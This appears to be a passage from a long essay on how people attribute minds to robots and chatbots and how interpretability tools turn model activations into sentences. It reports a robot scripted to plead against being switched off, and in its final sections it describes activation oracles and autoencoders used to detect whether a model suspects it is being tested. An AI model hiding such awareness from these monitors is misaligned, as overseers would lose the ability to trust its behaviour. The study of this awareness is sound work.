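Spatola and his colleagues also expected people who enjoy hard thinking to give fewer mental explanations, on the theory that such explanations are an easy default that takes effort to correct. The correlations were small (0.22 and 0.26) but in the opposite direction, which is evidence against treating every mental explanation as a failure to think. In their results section, they nonetheless describe this finding as what they had predicted.

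The test also lacks a natural standard of comparison. When Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human in place of iCub, participants found the task very strange and the human robotic. Researchers can therefore use the test to compare people, stories or robots, but not to determine what score would be too high.

### Politeness to computers

Behaviour might seem more trustworthy than questionnaire answers because people have less opportunity to choose their words. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers, a view known as "computers are social actors". One of those rules is politeness. If a teacher asks how good her own lesson was, most people answer more kindly than they would if somebody else asked.

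Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, looked for the same difference with machines. Thirty participants did a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated its performance. Some answered on the same computer, some on another, identical computer, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favourably, and their ratings varied less. A second study, with 30 more participants and computers that spoke, had the same result.

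One strength of the design is that each participant saw only one condition, so it would have been hard to guess what the researchers wanted. Politeness towards the programmer also doesn't easily explain the result, since the programmer would presumably hear about ratings entered on either computer.

Nass and Youngme Moon argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) that people follow social rules out of habit when a machine provides the right cues, not because they believe computers have feelings. They pointed out that experienced users firmly deny that computers deserve social treatment. On their interpretation, the politeness effect is not overattribution.

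Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original politeness experiment and reported in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. She suggests that the effect may occur only with new technology and wear off as people get used to it. Another possibility is that the effect was never as large or as general as it seemed. With about ten people in each condition, the 1999 experiments could reliably detect only a very large difference. Her result doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody can repeat the experiment on people from the 1990s. It also doesn't show how people would respond to a robot with a face.

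### A robot that asks to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Aike Horstmann and her colleagues had 85 participants each talk with Nao, a small humanoid robot that spoke in either a chatty, humanlike style or a purely functional one. The experimenter then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the researchers had programmed Nao to object, saying "No! Please do not switch me off!" and pleading that it was scared of the dark.

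Thirteen of the 43 people (30%) left the robot on. The other 30 took about twice as long on average to switch it off as people whose robot stayed silent. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will.

These reasons make the study better evidence of attribution than politeness ratings are, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The experimenter had offered participants a choice, so when the robot objected, they could reasonably have wondered whether they should leave it on. People also hesitate when a laptop displays a warning not to turn it off during an update, without thinking the laptop is afraid. A useful comparison would be a robot that gave a purely technical reason for staying on.

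Surprisingly, people hesitated longest when the robot objected after a functional conversation rather than a chatty one. Horstmann and her colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with people's impression of a task-focused machine. If they are right, confusion caused part of the delay, so a longer pause does not mean that someone sees more of a mind in the robot.

### Belief, pretence or a manner of speaking

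The same questionnaire response, that a robot is frightened, could come from someone who believes it, someone playing along with a fiction, someone using "frightened" as a convenient description of how the robot behaves, or someone giving the answer they think the researcher wants.

Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, observes that many studies examine the attribution of mental states to robots, but few explicitly investigate whether people believe that robots' minds exist. He suggests that Dennett's influence may be one reason, since on a common reading of the intentional stance it hardly matters whether the attributed beliefs exist. Marchesi and her colleagues allow that people may only treat robots as if they had mental states.

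Different kinds of evidence also disagree. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke's *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies. People tended to attribute mental states more to humans than to robots, and more to robots than to computers, though how socially a machine behaved seemed to affect the pattern. The review also found conflicts between what people said and what their non-verbal behaviour or brain activity indicated. For instance, *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which human partners engaged the areas associated with thinking about other minds, but a robot and a computer program did not. The earlier study of unpredictable gadgets, however, found more activity in similar regions. The tasks differed, so neither result is a general test of sincerity.

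Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer developed the idea of pretence into a full account in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023). They ask why people who know robots are machines still talk to them as if they were agents. They argue that people treat a social robot as they treat a puppet. A child watching a puppet show is aware of the cloth on a hand, sees that it is meant to look like a crocodile, and imagines the crocodile. Likewise, someone facing Nao can be aware of the plastic and motors, see them as the figure of a small person, and imagine a character who fears the dark.

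On this account, the 13 people who left Nao on need not have been mistaken. They may have felt sorry for the character, as filmgoers feel sorry for people they know are fictional. The account also explains why people can switch easily between greeting a robot and looking for its power button, and why some refuse to play along.

Clark and Fischer's article was published with many replies. Byron Reeves, who had worked with Nass, objected that people respond to things that move and talk as real social agents, not as representations of agents. Dawson Petersen and Amit Almor argued that people also respond socially to things that depict nothing, so more general mental processes would explain the behaviour better. The randomly moving darts support this objection better than Heider and Simmel's film does, because the film depicted a fight. People avoided darts that faced them, and it is hard to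 see this as playing along with a story.

Bertram Malle and Xuan Zhao pointed out that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are depictions and sometimes that people think of them as depictions. The difference matters for overattribution because a robot could be only a depiction while some of its users sincerely but mistakenly believe that it is afraid. Walter Veit and Heather Browning were more sympathetic, and proposed that people move between Dennett's design stance and his intentional stance.

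Some cases may not require pretence either. Airenti (2018) argues in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* that anthropomorphism arises when a thing takes the place of a human partner in an interaction, whatever the person believes about its nature. A driver who pleads with her car to start is treating it as a partner, but she can do so without believing that it can hear her or imagining a character who can.

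Each of these accounts is probably true of some people at some times, which makes them hard to test against one another. If a researcher counts every friendly gesture as playing along and every unfriendly one as refusing to, no behaviour could refute the depiction account. Testing that account requires cases in which belief and pretence would lead people to act differently.

One indirect approach is to ask people how confident they are in their explanations. Marchesi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke in which people explained a robot's actions in much the same mental terms as a human's, but were less confident about the robot. Lower confidence might mean that they did not mean the explanations quite literally, but they might equally have been unsure which mental state to choose.

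Researchers can also hold a robot's behaviour fixed and change only the description of it. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, built a simulator for this purpose. A language model explains the same action in terms of mental states, goals or mechanisms. If people attributed more mind to the robot after reading the mental-state version, that would show that wording influences attribution, but they might still not mean it literally.

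A more direct test would check whether people rely on the belief outside the situation in which they expressed it. Someone who really believes that Nao fears the dark should expect it to avoid an unlit room, and should object if its owner stores it in a cupboard overnight. If they were only playing along, they would have no reason to do either once the game is over.

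## What do people attribute to chatbots, and what changes their judgement?

In one survey, two thirds of Americans thought ChatGPT might be conscious. In another, about a fifth thought some existing AI was sentient, and in a third, the typical American saw a 5% chance that any AI has experiences. The researchers asked different questions and counted the answers differently. A change in public opinion is unlikely to explain the gap, because all three figures come from 2023 and 2024.

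### Two thirds, a fifth or 5%

In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). 67% chose 2 or higher, which counted as seeing some possibility of consciousness. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* later reused the scale. In *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) cite the 67% result as evidence that the belief is not limited to "a few peculiar individuals".

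A rating of 10 on this scale is hard to interpret. The person might think ChatGPT is slightly conscious, think there is a small chance it is fully conscious, or have no idea and not want to rule it out. Suppose ten people answer 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 50 and 80. A newspaper could truthfully report that 70% of them see some possibility of consciousness in ChatGPT, or that 90% of them chose the lower half of the scale.

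*Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports a similar result from Poland, where 74% of 1,736 people attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 100. This makes it less likely that the American result was due to chance in a small sample, but the 74% again includes people whose ratings were only slightly above the minimum.

In their own survey, Kang and colleagues asked 123 South Koreans how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, had subjective consciousness. Only 11 chose 1, the lowest of five options, so the researchers conclude that over 90% thought AI could be conscious in some way. But 18 of the other 112 chose 2, which most readers would take to mean "unlikely", and only 57 of the 123, or 46%, chose 4 or 5.

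The figure of a fifth comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run in the United States since 2021. Sentience usually means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, which is narrower than consciousness. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the survey asked in 2023 whether any existing AI was sentient, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. Someone who would have chosen 20 on Colombatto and Fleming's 100-point scale could choose "not sure" here. Adding the unsure to those who said yes gives 58%, which is not far from Colombatto and Fleming's result.

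In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, 18% of respondents told the Sentience Institute that sentient AI already existed, so the share barely changed when millions of people began talking to chatbots. But *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that perceptions of mind in AI and moral concern for its welfare rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. People may have come to see somewhat more mind in AI without becoming willing to call it sentient.

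### Researchers and the public

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked for probabilities. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. By subjective experience they meant perceiving and feeling things from a point of view of one's own. Some respondents estimated the chance that an AI with such experience would exist by a given date:

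| An AI system has subjective experience | AI researchers (median) | US public (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the time of the survey | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Because the researchers' median answer was 1%, Dreksler and colleagues could have reported that at least half of AI researchers see some possibility of experience in today's systems, had they counted every answer above zero. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* describes Colombatto and Fleming's result as evidence that ordinary people's intuitions can diverge from experts'. Dreksler and colleagues found a much smaller gap between researchers and the public than that suggests, although publishing on AI does not make someone an expert on consciousness. A minority in each group gave high probabilities, which raised the averages to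 12% for researchers and 16% for the public.

The public and researchers disagreed more about which tasks require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books at a human level. Most researchers did not think it necessary for any of the listed tasks. Someone who believes that good therapy requires feelings, and then has a good session with a chatbot, has a reason to conclude that the chatbot has feelings. People could therefore attribute feelings to AI more often as it becomes more capable, even if they don't become more gullible.

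Opinions about future AI also depend on the question. In 2021, the Sentience Institute's respondents put the chance that AI would be sentient within 100 years at 60% on average, close to what the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey expected by 2100. But when *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* asked how likely it was that a computer could "ever become conscious", the average answer was only 2.28 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). In the experiments in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 people imagined interacting with future systems, some of them indistinguishable from humans in appearance and behaviour. On average, they thought even the most advanced systems were about as conscious as an ant.

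These views are compatible. A person can expect at least one of the many AI systems built before 2100 to be conscious and still doubt that a particular system is, especially if the only evidence is humanlike behaviour. Participants were also split in a way the average doesn't show. Many gave the most advanced systems very low ratings, and many others gave them very high ones.

### A five-minute video

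Comparing surveys shows that people's answers vary with the question, but experiments are needed to find out what changes their judgement of the same system. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos about language models or no video.

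The three videos each lasted less than five minutes and shared a narrator and much of their material. One presented the models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools and gave tips for writing requests. The third, the companion video, compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and ended by calling the models "social and intelligent beings". It also showed the model as a robot, while the other two showed it as a box.

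Everyone then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, mostly taken from Weisman and colleagues' list, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). The capacities fell into three groups:

| Capacities | After the companion video | All other participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive (such as reasoning and remembering) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional (including intentions and self-awareness) | 2.15 | 1.62 |
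| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Participants were randomly assigned to videos, so the companion video caused the higher cognitive and emotional ratings. The researchers cannot separate the effect of its wording from that of its picture, because both changed together. The effect remained when they excluded the five capacities the video had mentioned, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard.

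The participants who watched a video may still have been trusting the narrator. Chen and colleagues told them to answer from their prior experience and from what they had just learned. If a narrator who seems well informed says that language models show empathy, viewers can reasonably raise their ratings a little. They have made a mistake only if the narrator was wrong, as when Szymanek and colleagues' participants trusted false odds.

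The change was also modest. Emotional ratings rose by about half a point but stayed near the bottom of the scale, so the typical viewer of the companion video still thought that language models had little emotional life. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The Sentience Institute found in 2024 that Prolific users express less moral concern for AI than a national sample does, so the effect on the wider public might be larger or smaller.

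A popular explanation of overattribution, which the Polish survey also suggests, is that people probably see consciousness in ChatGPT partly because they do not understand how it works. If so, explaining next-word prediction should lower their ratings. The machine video explained it, but its viewers rated the minds of language models about as highly as people who saw no video did. Cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall, though emotional ratings had little. Perhaps five minutes is too short, or perhaps people see no conflict between predicting words and reasoning about things.

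People who saw any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than people who saw none (4.95 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale), but the two groups' average ratings of mind did not differ reliably.

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect. Cognitive ratings were lower overall than nine months earlier (5.22 against 5.58), while emotional ratings hardly changed. Language models had not become less capable, so people's ratings do not simply follow what the models can do. But the researchers had changed how they selected participants, which might account for some of the fall.

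Seeing more mind in a model did not make people trust it more. In the original experiment, people who had watched the companion video trusted language models' output less than people who had watched the tool video. In the replication, participants also answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious chatbot called Theta. The videos had no overall effect on how often they accepted its answers, but the machine video made them less likely to accept self-contradictory ones.

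*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports that participants also saw more consciousness in an imagined system if they felt an emotional connection to it, if experts said it was conscious, if it had a body, or if it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. Ratings rose most when the AI had gradually developed out of a human being and kept that person's memories. Some of these details are relevant to whether a system is conscious. Expert opinion is evidence, and on several theories of consciousness an exact copy of a brain would be a much better candidate than a chatbot. It is less clear why a participant's feelings of closeness should count as evidence about what the system feels.

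### Talk about feelings

Chen and colleagues changed what people heard about language models, whereas Kang and colleagues studied what a model wrote, using 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus. They scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, including emotion, empathy, knowledge and self-reflection. Their 123 respondents, who knew that an AI had written the passages, then rated how conscious the AI seemed in each one.

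The researchers analysed each respondent separately to see which features went with that person's higher ratings of consciousness. For 41 of the 123 people, the features did not reliably predict the ratings. Among the other 82, self-reflection was a significant predictor for 39 people and emotion for 35, and both mostly went with higher ratings. Knowledge was also significant for 39, but it mostly went with lower ratings. So Claude tended to seem more conscious in passages where it examined its own inner states than in passages where it displayed a wide range of facts.

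These are correlations across passages, because the researchers did not alter the text. A passage in which a model reflects on its own nature is also likely to mention consciousness, use the word "I" and express doubt, and any of these could have affected the reader. To isolate one feature, an experimenter could write two versions of the same reply, such as "I feel sad that the trip was cancelled" and "It is sad that the trip was cancelled", and show them to different people.

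The feature scores may also be rough. Three of the researchers assigned them on a scale from 1 to 5, where scores can differ by at most 4 points, but their stated rule for resolving disagreements applied when scores differed by more than 4.

People also differed in how they responded to the same cue. Kang and colleagues divided the 82 respondents into seven groups, and fluent writing made the model seem more conscious to one group and less conscious to another. With about 12 people per group on average, the exact division is not very reliable, but *AI models as consciousness attributors* makes the broader point that a cue can push different people in opposite directions. If that is right, a chatbot's makers could not get everyone to see the right amount of mind in it just by adjusting its style.

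### Does using chatbots change people's minds?

Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. In Kang and colleagues' survey, people who used chatbots more thought it more likely that Claude was conscious (a correlation of 0.31), as did people who said they knew more about language models (0.34).

These correlations do not show that using a chatbot makes people see a mind in it. People who already suspect that chatbots have minds may enjoy them more and use them more. Enthusiasm about technology could also lead to both heavy use and generous ratings.

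One part of Chen and colleagues' repeat study does provide causal evidence, but for the opposite effect. They randomly varied whether participants rated language models before or after working with Theta's answers. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already seen Theta's answers gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41 against 5.83). The difference was similar among people who had watched the tool video. But Chen and colleagues had deliberately put contradictions in half of Theta's answers, so the result shows that a few minutes with an unreliable chatbot can lower people's opinion of language models' abilities. The study did not test the effect of months of friendly conversation with a good one.

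In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that Americans were using chatbots more than ever. If heavy use leads people to attribute minds to chatbots, this belief should become more common as use grows. But the correlation between use and belief should weaken as less enthusiastic people start using chatbots if it exists only because enthusiasts adopted them first.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

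The Google engineer Blake Lemoine also knew that he was talking to a machine, and he knew far more about such machines than most people do. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, he concluded in 2022 that LaMDA was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and its own self-awareness. He sought legal representation for the model, which suggests that his belief was sincere, if the test is whether a person relies on an attribution outside the conversation that prompted it.

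Google rejected the claim and later dismissed him. Some commentators called the claim premature, and others complained that it distracted from more pressing AI risks. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* responds to the claim by comparing LaMDA's design with existing criteria for consciousness. It treats the claim as one example of a wider habit among scholars and journalists of describing language models in human terms.

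Lemoine's evidence closely matches the features that made Claude 3 Opus seem most conscious to Kang and colleagues' respondents, namely emotion and self-reflection. Whether it was good evidence depends on how likely LaMDA would have been to write the same things if it were not sentient. In the standard formula for updating on evidence,

odds after reading the transcripts = odds before × P(transcripts if sentient) / P(transcripts if not sentient)

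Here P is the probability of getting such transcripts. People often write about their feelings, so a model trained on human writing can learn to produce similar sentences whether or not it feels anything. If the transcripts are equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1, and they should not change anyone's mind. A critic could accept this argument without knowing anything about how LaMDA works internally.

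The same argument applies to a chatbot that denies having feelings. If its developer has trained it to say "I am only a language model", it will probably say so whether or not it has feelings. Someone who dismisses LaMDA's claims because of how it was trained cannot then treat a later model's denials as proof that it feels nothing.

### When people's judgements disagree

The companion video changed people's ratings of the same kind of system. Unless the groups used the scale differently, some of those ratings are wrong, but the experiment does not show which. Unreliable ratings also do not show that the system lacks the qualities people were rating.

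Judgements that change this easily are unreliable, including judgements that a chatbot has no mind. The lowest rating is not the accurate one just because it sounds the most sober. Some of the higher ratings are probably correct, since a language model that recalls a name from earlier in a conversation does remember it, in the functional sense in which a robot with a camera sees.

Experts cannot yet settle the harder cases. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that neither experts nor the public know whether AI is or soon will be conscious. He accepts that near-term AI may be incapable of consciousness, but denies that this is obvious. One of his reasons is that Stanislas Dehaene, the leading advocate of what is probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness, argued with two colleagues in 2017 that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward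 changes. Dehaene may be wrong, but he did not base his view on a chatbot's claims to have feelings.

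## How do tools turn a model's activations into sentences?

A chatbot's statements about its feelings are weak evidence of what goes on inside it. Its activations might be better evidence, but each one is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can read. Tools that translate activations into English rely on a token's list having the same length at every layer. This lets a list copied from the middle of the model fit where a word would normally go.

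### Inserting an activation into a prompt

Two research groups tried this in early 2024. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) ran a model on a text containing "CEO" and copied the activation at that word. They then ran the model on a prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat; hello → hello; ?", and replaced the activation at the question mark with the copied one. If the model continues the pattern by writing "CEO", the copied activation held enough information to identify the word. A prompt such as "Tell me facts about X", with the activation inserted at X, can produce a longer description.

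Ghandeharioun and colleagues read the last token of "Alexander the Great" layer by layer, inserting each layer's activation into a second run. The output went from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. They interpret this as the model gradually identifying whom the phrase refers to. The early activation may have held little more than the word "Great", which the second run then completed with a familiar phrase, so the output does not establish that the model first thought of Britain. The researchers accept that the computation after the insertion can add information.

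Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, placed the activation before a request to repeat the previous message. They noticed that the model often carried on writing after it had conveyed what the activation contained. "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction" might come from an activation that represents only Mount Everest. They therefore scored each word of the output:

relevance = P(word, with the activation inserted) − P(word, without it)

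Both probabilities take into account the words already written. Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.70 with the activation and 0.01 without it, which gives a relevance of 0.69. Once the model has written "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", the word "attraction" might have a probability of 0.60 with the activation and 0.58 without it, a relevance of only 0.02. The model probably wrote "attraction" because it often follows "popular tourist". But a low score does not prove that the activation lacks the idea, since an activation can contain an idea that the earlier words also make predictable.

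### Training on questions and answers

Neither method trains the model to read activations, so it receives a kind of input it has never processed in that position. LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024, adds this training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. A commercial language model writes the question, the answer and the text that produces the activation. The verbalizer learns to give the answer when it receives the activation and the question. Training scores it only on the words of the answer, according to *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026).

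Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from the LatentQA data. In it, a user asks an assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the conversation continues. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer is that it presents paradoxes involving quantum mechanics.

The correct answers used in training come from the text, so the method assumes that the activation represents what the text makes likely. This assumption is reasonable for topic or tone. But nobody has correct answers about what a model suspects or wants, so a verbalizer trained this way has to extrapolate to those questions from ones whose answers can be checked.

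### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, kept the question-and-answer format but used far more varied training data. Their oracles learned from about one million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearby text | 600,000 | Predict the words before or after the activation |
| Yes or no | 336,000 | Answer questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" |
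| Instructions to an assistant | The remainder | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |

Any text can supply examples for the first task, because the text contains the answer. This makes the training easy to expand, but about 60% of the examples therefore reward an oracle for recovering nearby words. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* warns that an oracle can then answer a question by paraphrasing the recovered text, which is called text inversion.

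A prompt to an oracle gives the number of the layer, a placeholder for each activation, and a question. Instead of replacing the oracle's own numbers at a placeholder, Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to them:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own list of numbers, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖h‖ is the length of h (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). The formula rescales v to the same length as h before adding it. The researchers first tried replacing h with v, as in LatentQA, but the numbers at the placeholders grew much larger during training, by a factor of 100,000 in one setup.

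The oracles could sometimes answer questions unlike any in their training. The researchers altered a model so that it hinted at a secret word but never stated it. An oracle trained only on activations from the unaltered model could sometimes name the word when asked.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), other researchers asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" In one version, the prompt forced the oracle to choose between the two words. The researchers compared the scores the oracle gave to each word, and asked the question with the options in both orders in case the oracle favoured the one it had read last.

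Changing the order of the answers does not remove the premise that the model has a belief about whether it is in evaluation or deployment. An oracle that must say "evaluation" or "deployment" cannot answer that the model has no belief about which it is in. The picture stories about the iCub robot had the same defect, since participants could not reject both explanations. An open question would help only a little, because Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty and found that the oracles often answered even when their confidence was low.

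### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs neither a question nor an answer key. It checks a description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one by repeating five steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and copy the activation at one token. The Claude versions use a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.
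2. Insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The prompt tells the verbalizer that it is "a meticulous AI researcher" and asks for four or five snippets of text describing the activation.
3. Let the verbalizer write a description. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a second attempt would give a different text.
4. Give the description, and nothing else, to the reconstructor. This is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. A final learned adjustment turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.
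5. Reward the verbalizer if the estimate is close to the original, and adjust the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, because a choice of words can't be adjusted slightly the way a number can. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to lower reconstruction errors more likely. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses eight descriptions per activation. If seven of them lead to an error of 0.20 and the eighth to 0.10, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like the eighth, without anyone having to judge whether it is true.

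The verbalizer isn't asked a specific question, so it can mention things that nobody thought to ask about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message, the verbalizer's descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention like this is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer, because asking an oracle whether the model took the user to be Russian would have suggested the answer.

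### The reconstruction score

The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

In this formula, h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstructor's estimate. To find the error for one activation, subtract the two lists number by number, square the differences and add them up. The size of L is hard to interpret alone, so researchers compare it with the error they would get by always guessing the average activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

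FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Imagine a set of just two activations, each with two numbers. Their average is (0.5, 0.5).

| Activation | Estimate | Squared error of the estimate | Squared error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The loss is 0.15 and the comparison error is 0.50, so the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The reconstructor did twice as badly on the second activation as on the first, but the overall score does not show this. As Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the score compares lists of numbers, not claims, so 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the sentences are true.

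### What the model "must be thinking about"

The loss does not require the descriptions to be in English, or even to make sense. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could in principle develop a private code and score just as high. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with two plain copies of the target model, training was unstable. The verbalizer had never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

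They therefore added a first stage of training. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They told Claude to focus on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. One text, about the arrest of Korean officials in 1519, breaks off in the middle of a title, at "Annals of the Jos". Claude noted that the dynasty's name needed completing, that the story was moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting, and that the text was written in the style of a formal chronicle.

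Claude wrote its summary from the text alone. The researchers paired this summary with the target model's activation at the last token, then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt to Claude "leads the witness", and say they did this to make the summaries resemble the descriptions they eventually wanted.

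The sample summary sensibly describes what anyone would need to know to continue the passage, and an activation probably does carry much of that information. The summary does not mention beliefs or feelings. After this stage the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4, so text in the style of Claude's summaries already let the reconstructor recover a substantial part of the activation. The five-step training then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models the researchers studied. Each doubling of the training steps added roughly the same amount, so the gains slowed as training continued.

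A penalty discourages the verbalizer from abandoning English during this second stage. Šekrst and Geld explain that the penalty measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the first stage (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A meaningless string of symbols might help the reconstructor, but the verbalizer would almost never have written it after the first stage. Making it common would therefore incur a large penalty, which could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

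The penalty only partly preserved the writing, and its quality declined steadily during training, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code. The writing also kept the short paragraphs with bold headings that Claude had used in its summaries throughout training.

### An independent version

Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed nearly the same design and published it in March 2026, two months before Anthropic's paper. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* describes his version, which reads the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights. He first trained the verbalizer on about 50,000 examples of answering questions and predicting nearby text, so he did not need another model's guesses about what Qwen was processing. He then ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with four descriptions for each activation and a penalty for departing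 from the original model's way of writing.

Chalnev scored the estimates by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction and ignores their lengths. His verbalizer reached about 0.8, which corresponds to an FVE of 0.6 or lower if both lists have length 1. In that case the squared error is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, and always guessing the average gives an error of at most 1.

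In one of his examples, the text is a word problem about Alice, who gives apples to Bob. At the word "She", the verbalizer described a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. It had recovered a female character giving away countable objects, but its description specified a particular girl and particular objects. The description was more precise than the information recovered, as in Dennett's example of the diner and his beans.

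Other researchers have extended the approach. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes Oracle Lens, which turns an activation into phrases and can also turn phrases back into an activation. Bazzani and Mossing gave their verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once, because a secret word or an artificially added concept sometimes showed up more reliably in earlier layers than in the one the basic method reads. So a tool that reads only one layer can miss something the target model represents in other layers.

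### In what sense AI builds these tools

Human researchers devised these methods, chose the data and wrote the prompts. Language models do most of the remaining work, including reading the activations and writing many of the first training texts.

Language models also judge much of the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims in descriptions and check them against the text to measure how often the descriptions were false. Another model graded whether a description showed that the target model suspected it was being tested. This was hard to judge because a description can call a text an exam question without showing that the target suspects it is being examined. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the model graded descriptions as a person would, but a person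 can be wrong about what a description reveals.

For a final 50 rounds of training, Bazzani and Mossing used the judge, a language model, to reward claims it could verify and penalise ones it could refute. This made the verbalizer's checkable claims more accurate. When they used the judge throughout training, however, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A verbalizer can avoid false claims by claiming very little, much as observer D in the signal detection example avoided false alarms by being strict.

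In the Claude version, the target, verbalizer, reconstructor, summary writer and judge all come from the same model family. If that family tends to attribute suspicion and motives to machines, none of these models is well suited to detecting that bias.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Older tools produce output that is harder to read but leaves less room for invented details. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is a score for one property, such as whether a text is in French, and researchers have to train a new probe for each property. A probe that detects test-like prompts can give a wrong score, but a score can't include an invented detail, such as that somebody designed the test to manipulate the model.

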